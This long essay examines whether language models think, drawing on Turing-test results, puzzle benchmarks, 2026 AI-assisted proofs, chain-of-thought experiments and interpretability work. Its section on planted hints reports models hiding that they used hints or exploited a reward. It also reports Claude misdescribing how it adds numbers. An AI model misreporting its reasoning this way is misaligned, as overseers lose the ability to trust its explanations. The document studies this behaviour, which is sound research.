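|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

Interrogators who were guessing would pick the machine as the human half the time, so the models with a persona passed. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real people it competed against. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed in Finnish, though only 36 people completed that experiment.

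The results also suggest that the test doesn't mainly measure thinking. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without further training, so it presumably changed the model's manner much more than its ability to reason. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

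Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a real person can lose by writing in the wrong one. Most interrogators never checked whether the witness could work anything out, which is a good reason to reject Rapaport's first claim, that anything that passes can think. Rapaport concludes that whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That may be right about the social effects of chatbots, but it doesn't help decide whether "thinking" literally describes what they do.

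Tests that psychologists designed for people can measure something different in a model. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs. A character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that the character believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass this test. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer. It seemed to have matched the question to a familiar story. But other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the question spelled out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may have failed to infer what the character could see, rather than failed to track the character's beliefs. If so, neither the pass nor the failure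 clearly shows whether it can track beliefs.

### The puzzles that reasoning models failed

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

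The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the versions that wrote no chain of thought did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, and both scored about zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, although three pairs take only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help.

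Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero for failing to do the impossible.
- A list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move. Thirteen disks would therefore need about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.
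- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

The first two objections are correct, but they affect only the largest puzzles. The moves for eight disks take about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models cut long answers short even when they have room to continue. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list would have been correct. The program shows that the models could reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry out the steps themselves.

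A better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $T$ moves right with probability $p^T$. At 99% per move, this comes to:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Such a model would seem to fail suddenly at around eight disks, even though no new kind of error starts there. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that the models couldn't use a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up.

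This doesn't explain River Crossing, because small errors hardly matter over 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger crossings, which are probably rare on the web. If so, the models relied on familiar examples more than a good reasoner would.

### From failing to not thinking

People fail at these puzzles too. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) describes a 1979 study in which a beginner at the Tower of Hanoi found new strategies over four attempts at the five-disk version. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, even if they knew the method, and many would give up, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they can't think.

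A model's failure at a task shows that it doesn't think only if anything that thinks could do the task. Long puzzles don't meet this condition, because people fail them too. A sceptic can answer that people fail because they get bored or lose their place, whereas a model fails for reasons that show it was never reasoning. That might be true, but then the evidence is the kind of mistake rather than the score. *LEAD* (2026) helps distinguish kinds of mistake by giving the model the strategy and asking for the position after every move, so that a grader can tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces. A person who knows the strategy can easily lose track, and this would be poor evidence that the person wasn't thinking.

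These failures still count as evidence despite the universality proofs, which show only that some prompt would have worked. But a failure is evidence only about the models tested, and it can go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, though it had found a new result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* was a fair summary at the time.

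### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

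In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result, reported in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

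The third result concerns 3-SAT. Given $n$ switches and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives a method whose exponent becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

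Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them. This refutes one argument against thinking machines, that language models can only repeat what they have read. The proofs also refute the argument that models can't discover anything new, which is the inference Masley complained about. Even if the models only recombined known ideas, mathematicians do the same, and recombining ideas isn't much of a limitation if it can produce these proofs.

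It is also no longer plausible that people always supply the important ideas. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and so may have supplied important ideas there, but that explanation isn't plausible for the 3-SAT algorithm.

The argument that errors must add up until long reasoning becomes impossible also fails, because the formula $p^T$ holds only if nobody corrects a mistake. Lean rejects an invalid step, so the model can try again. The long proofs therefore show what a model can do with a checker, whereas Shojaee and colleagues deliberately tested models without tools. Human mathematicians also rely on checking, and hardly anyone gets a long proof right at the first attempt.

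Searle's argument survives. He would say that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's lookup machine, from his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", is the best-known reason to doubt that good answers are enough to show intelligence. Block imagines that programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the interrogator types a first message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. It would pass any imitation game of up to an hour, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

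Nobody could build this machine. In the 15-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. Suppose each of those messages has ten words, and that ten different words would make sense at each point. This gives $10^{10}$ possible messages, and for 11 of them

$$(10^{10})^{11} = 10^{110}$$

possible sequences. The table needs a reply for each one, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The estimate is probably low, since interrogators could write up to 300 characters at a time.

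This doesn't refute Block's main claim, that behaving intelligently isn't the same as being intelligent. The claim requires only that we can describe a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent, even if that machine wouldn't fit into the universe.

The size of Block's table does matter when we use behaviour as evidence. A complete table would be too large to build, so a real machine that holds a good conversation must work out at least some of its replies. Block's example therefore gives us little reason to suspect that an actual chatbot only looks things up. But the chatbot might still rely on a large collection of shortcuts, and most people wouldn't call every such collection thinking.

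A similar machine for mathematics would print every possible string of symbols in order of length and check each one in Lean. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it would plainly not be thinking about prime numbers. But with 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ strings of just 100 characters, so this machine couldn't have found a 17-million-line proof by November. Claude and Alpöge must have had some way of telling which ideas were worth trying.

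### Ability and process

Performance can show that a system has an ability and rule out some explanations of how the system performs the task. A model that proves a previously unproved theorem can do at least some of what mathematicians do by thinking. If "thinking" just means having such abilities, then the model literally thinks.

Most people also use "thinking" to mean something about how the work gets done. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov considered far fewer and relied on his judgement of which ones mattered. People could agree that both played chess at the highest level and still disagree about whether Deep Blue was thinking.

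A proof reveals little about how a person or a model found it. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean file contains every step of the argument but none of the ideas that Claude tried and dropped. To find out what led Claude to its suggestion, researchers would have to examine what it wrote along the way and what happened inside the network.

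## Whether the written reasoning is the thinking

The text a reasoning model writes before its answer could be part of its thinking, a record of thinking that happens inside the network, or a by-product that sounds like thinking only because the model learned from human writing. To tell these apart, researchers ask whether the text affects the answer and whether it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. Either can be true without the other. A shopping list affects what someone buys without explaining why they want it, and the minutes of a meeting can be accurate without influencing the meeting.

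### Planted hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions using it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint, and the researchers adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

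*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and a similar test of 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, C. Others said that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation, or that someone had found C by getting into the answer key without permission. The five hints that added text caused 10,276 switches to the hinted answer, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and the earlier conversation 35.5%.

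DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledging a hint was looser. The standard greatly affects the rate. For the figures above, another language model judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. Accepting any phrase such as "the professor believes" instead raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as their reason.

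Some of the unacknowledged switches may also be accidental. When Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in about 3% of runs. With the hint about an earlier conversation, which models acknowledged least, they switched in about 11%. If most of that 3% is chance, chance could explain roughly a quarter of the switches with that hint.

The chain of thought is at least a fuller record than the explanation users see. In a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though the answers may leave out the hint simply because the task only requires selecting an option.

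Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models also did this sort of thing, though less than other models.

All this shows that the text is an incomplete record of what influenced the answer. The model may still use the text to reach that answer, because it can leave out one influence and rely on everything it does write down.

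### Writing after the answer is settled

Some of the written reasoning does seem to contribute nothing to the answer, particularly on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS partway through their chains of thought and made them answer at once. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its hidden states, and used another language model to check whether the unfinished text had reached an answer.

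On a general knowledge test, the interrupted models and the probe could often give the final answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in its answer never changed.

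Graduate-level science questions gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1 started close to guessing, and its early answers improved at about the same rate as the text moved towards a conclusion. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and "genuine" when it hasn't. "Performative" is a little unfair, since a student who is sure of an answer may also check the other options. But if the checking never changes the answer, a reader would be wrong to take the text for the process of deciding.

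### Dots in place of words

Since a chain of thought also gives the model more forward passes, the extra computation alone might explain why it helps. Researchers can test this by replacing the words with meaningless filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small network to detect whether any three numbers in a list of two-digit numbers add up to a multiple of ten in both digit positions. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, for example, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. The network failed on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but answered perfectly when a row of dots came before the answer.

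The dots help because the network computes a separate set of hidden states at each one. One dot's states can hold the sum of the first pair of numbers, another's can hold the sum of the next pair, and a later layer can check whether a third number brings any of these sums to the required total. But every dot passes through the same fixed number of layers, so unlike written steps, dots don't remove the limit on problems such as the ball under the cups. The network also needed special training to use the dots, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from them.

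Newer models benefit from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. They also report Ryan Greenblatt's earlier finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

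The models were using the filler dots to work on the problem. When Brauer and colleagues took the hidden states at the dots from a run on one system of equations and put them into a run on another, the answer changed about 35% of the time. In about 6% of cases, the model gave the answer to the system the hidden states came from. If any thinking happens in these cases, it happens in the hidden states, because the dots contain no written reasoning.

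Writing out a normal chain of thought seems to make the model do a different computation from the one it does with filler dots. With filler, the intermediate values appeared layer by layer, in the same order as when the model answers immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether intermediate text has to be about the problem. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some learned to write only the path. Others learned to write a search log first, like those produced by A*, a standard algorithm that explores promising squares and records each one. For another group, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the correct path but the log of an unrelated maze.

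Networks that wrote only the path solved 10% of new mazes, while those trained on the right logs solved 80% and those trained on the wrong logs solved 83%. On a more cave-like type of maze, networks trained on the wrong logs solved 89%, compared with 56% for those trained on the right logs. Networks trained on a mixture of right and wrong logs did worse than either group, which suggests that consistent logs mattered more than correct ones.

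A log of the wrong maze can't contain the working for the right one, so these networks must have found the path some other way, perhaps by using the extra tokens as filler. Developers of reasoning models usually reward right answers instead of training on wrong logs. This didn't make the logs more reliable when Valmeekam and colleagues tried it on the networks trained on correct cave-maze logs, though one might expect it to favour text that helps. Accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct solutions that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. The check was strict, and many of the invalid logs may have been nearly right, because one illegal step in thousands of tokens made a whole log invalid.

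Kambhampati and colleagues, some of whom ran the maze study, base their objection to calling such text "thinking" partly on these results. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), they accept that the text helps the model but deny that it needs to mean anything to a reader. They suggest it works like an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write because it makes a right answer more likely. Any sense people find in it may be left over from human writing in the training data. The text can also mislead users. In one of the group's experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answers.

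Long chains of thought don't reliably indicate effort either. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long log when given an open space with no walls between the start and the goal.

Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing about the "aha moment", the phrase DeepSeek's researchers used when their model wrote "aha" and changed course. They argue that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, because each forward pass differs from the last only by one more token of text. But a model does have internal states, even though it could recompute them all from the text, and they can change a lot as it writes. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about twice as often per step in chains where the probe was less than fully confident. They found no consistent pattern in whether these remarks came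 before or after the changes in confidence. The remarks therefore carry some information about what is happening inside the model, but not enough for a reader to treat each "aha" as the moment of discovery.

### When the text carries the working

The maze networks show that intermediate text can help without containing any of the working, but in other experiments the text does contain it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small language model to multiply. The model was almost always right when it wrote out the steps. Without them, its accuracy began to drop at three-digit numbers, and it failed completely on larger ones.

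They then changed single digits in the working. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model first works out 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and the final result is 59451. When they changed the carried 2 to a 4, the next step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, and the model wrote 59471. A person continuing from the altered notes would get the same answer. This shows that the model was using the digits in the text, and not merely the extra room to compute that the text provides.

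The model didn't always use what it wrote. When it multiplied 7967 by 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit of the working, but the model still wrote the correct product. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1. A model trained on working that contained only numbers and symbols did about as well as one trained on full sentences, so the sentences in a chain of thought may contribute little to the answer even where the numbers are essential.

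Large reasoning models are harder to mislead. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps and random characters into the chains of nine reasoning models, then had the models continue from the damaged text. The models usually still reached the right answer. But they didn't ignore the text, since irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the chain, and the models often recovered after writing something like "wait" or "let me check".

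However, rewording the chain without changing its meaning made the text shorter and the answers worse. Von Recum and colleagues think the answers got worse because the rewording removed expressions of doubt that lead a model to check its work. If so, even a "hmm" can affect what the model does next. They used only problems that every model could already solve, so recovery may be less common on harder ones. Long chains also tend to be repetitive. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), a model can often get the right answer from the remaining steps after an important one is removed. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the altered step.

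A model's written reasoning helps it solve some problems but contributes almost nothing to others, depending mostly on whether the model could have solved the problem without it. Similarly, most people can multiply 6 by 7 without writing anything down, but they need paper to multiply 8493 by 7967.

### Reasoning without writing

Even when a model needs to store intermediate results, it doesn't need to store them as text. Zhu, Wang and Sui replaced the written digits of each intermediate number with a single list of values that the model could read back. The model multiplied about as well as before, though it did worse on some problems with larger numbers.

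Some experimental models write no intermediate steps at all. Those in Zhu, Peng and colleagues' survey either pass a hidden state directly to the next step instead of turning it into a token, or send it through the same layers several times. In one such model, described in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), removing the early hidden steps often changed the answer. Transplanting the whole series of steps from one problem into another pushed the second problem's answer towards the first's, much as it did with the dots.

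It makes more sense to treat the written text as something a model can think with, if it thinks at all, than as the thinking itself. These models still work through a problem in steps that determine the answer when they aren't writing their reasoning out. Similarly, someone who does a division in their head has thought about it just as much as someone who uses paper.

### People also misreport their reasons

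People also fail to report hints that influenced them. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swung slightly. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most said the idea had just come to them. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the swinging cord.

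Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed this experiment in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), along with several of their own. In one, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and instead give whatever reason seems plausible.

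These people explained themselves afterwards, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so it is more like someone who thinks aloud while working. Psychologists generally trust such reports more than later explanations, but people can only say aloud what they have noticed. Someone in Maier's room who talked the whole time might still never have mentioned the cord. The comparison with Maier's subjects also fails when a model mentions a hint but doesn't present it as its reason, because those subjects mostly seemed unaware of the hint. A model that reads "the professor believes C" and then makes an independent case for C is more like a person who knows about an influence and plays it down.

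Maier's subjects solved the problem without knowing how they had done it, and no one concludes from this that they weren't thinking. Similarly, an unfaithful chain of thought is evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge or candour, but not direct evidence that it isn't thinking.

Unfaithfulness does weaken one argument that models think. We have plenty of other reasons to believe that people think, so finding that their explanations are wrong barely weakens that belief. Fluent written reasoning is a large part of what persuades people that language models think. If the text can look the same whether or not it had anything to do with the answer, reading it isn't enough, and someone who believes that the model thinks needs evidence from experiments like the one with the altered carry.

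Perfectly faithful written reasoning wouldn't show that a model thinks, either. A thermostat could display "heating on because the room is below 19 degrees" and be right every time without thinking.

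## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can also run experiments like the one with the altered carry on values inside the network, all of which they can read and change. Knowing which values to change is hard because a model produces a huge number of them for each token.

### Finding features and changing them

A network's neurons are simple units that each combine many values into one. They are hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore began to train a second network to redescribe the neurons' activity using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature is active in passages about Houston, Austin and the Alamo, they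 might label it "Texas".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features influenced the next token and how those features influenced one another. The features only approximate the real network, so each graph is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they made groups of features more or less active in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph implied. They chose the features' labels before measuring the results.

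A test like this can show more than a correlation. Millière and Buckner point out that decoding information from a network's internal values shows only that the information is there, not that the network relies on it. The "tuned" transistors in the microprocessor study are an example. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model. The model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using that information.

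If changing part of a network makes its answer worse, that is still fairly weak evidence, because damage to many other parts might do the same. It is stronger evidence if the change produces a different answer that the researchers predicted.

### The step through Texas

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital. The answer is the same either way, and the model never writes "Texas".

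According to the graph, Claude did some of both. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There was also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then changed each group of features:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
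| Suppress "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. This replacement is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". The step from state to capital seems to work on whichever state the features represent. When Lindsey and colleagues put in features for places that aren't US states, they had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer, so the step may be partly specialised for states.

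In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of features from a second network. Their method picked out 257 neurons that influenced the answer about Dallas. They chose 23 with especially clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. They also tested a single neuron on 50 similar questions. On most of them, changing the neuron's activity made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, as if it had taken the first step and not the second.

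### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, even though it produces one token at a time.

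Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began with the moon casting its light. Without intervention, Claude ended the second line with "peaceful night", but with "rabbit" activated, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

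In the carrot poem, only changes made to the features at the line-break token had an effect. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" and so led towards a phrase that could end in "a starving rabbit".

This is good evidence that a system that outputs one token at a time can prepare for a token several words ahead. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or the features the researchers used may not capture some of its plans.

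The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are among the successes. The examples therefore show that models can work in these ways, but not how often they do.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a table, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Claude doesn't seem to carry a 1 the way children learn to at school.

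When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found the same two routes when they examined the longer prompt that included this question. Claude presumably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and the method it uses from training on many sums. Here too a model misreported its own process, although Claude gave this explanation after the answer and not as a chain of thought.

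The features for 6 and 9 were also active in text that didn't explicitly ask for addition. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, which dates that volume to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "6 plus 9" in the citation example with features for "9 plus 9", Claude changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8.

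Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to write "9", but other features respond to the rest of the expression and help turn the 9 into 27.

### Board positions in models trained on moves

Board games provide a simpler test of whether a network can represent something it has never seen. In Othello, two players place discs on a board and flip each other's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and they could use probes to determine from its hidden states what was on each square. When they changed the hidden states to represent a different disc on one square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

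Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the results depend heavily on how researchers classify the board position. Li's group asked whether each disc was black or white, and needed a fairly complicated probe. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe worked if they asked whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li's group had looked for the categories that seemed natural to them, but the model had organised the board in a way that suited its task.

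A network can also make good predictions from a poor picture of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours. The Othello result therefore may not hold for every model that predicts well.

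### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

The features in the Claude experiments come from a second network, so they might partly reflect how researchers trained that network. Several studies in autumn 2026 examined neurons directly instead.

Many researchers had explained the mixed neurons by superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so a single neuron reveals little. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to have grown from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters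 "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

A neuron may also seem less coherent than it is if researchers examine only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both of these unrelated contexts, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%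 or fewer of the cases sampled.

Someone could understand every neuron in a language model and still be unable to follow what the neurons do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needs 37.9%, but the largest needs about twenty times as many in total. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition may be absent from the neurons but present in the running total of values that each layer passes to the next, which would make both sides partly right.

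Interventions can mislead too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single pattern that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. So an effect at one strength doesn't reveal what a pattern represents in normal use. Hewitt built this pattern on purpose, and ordinary features may not behave like it. But some of the experiments on Claude used unnaturally strong changes, so their results are more convincing where the same features have the expected effect in several different prompts.

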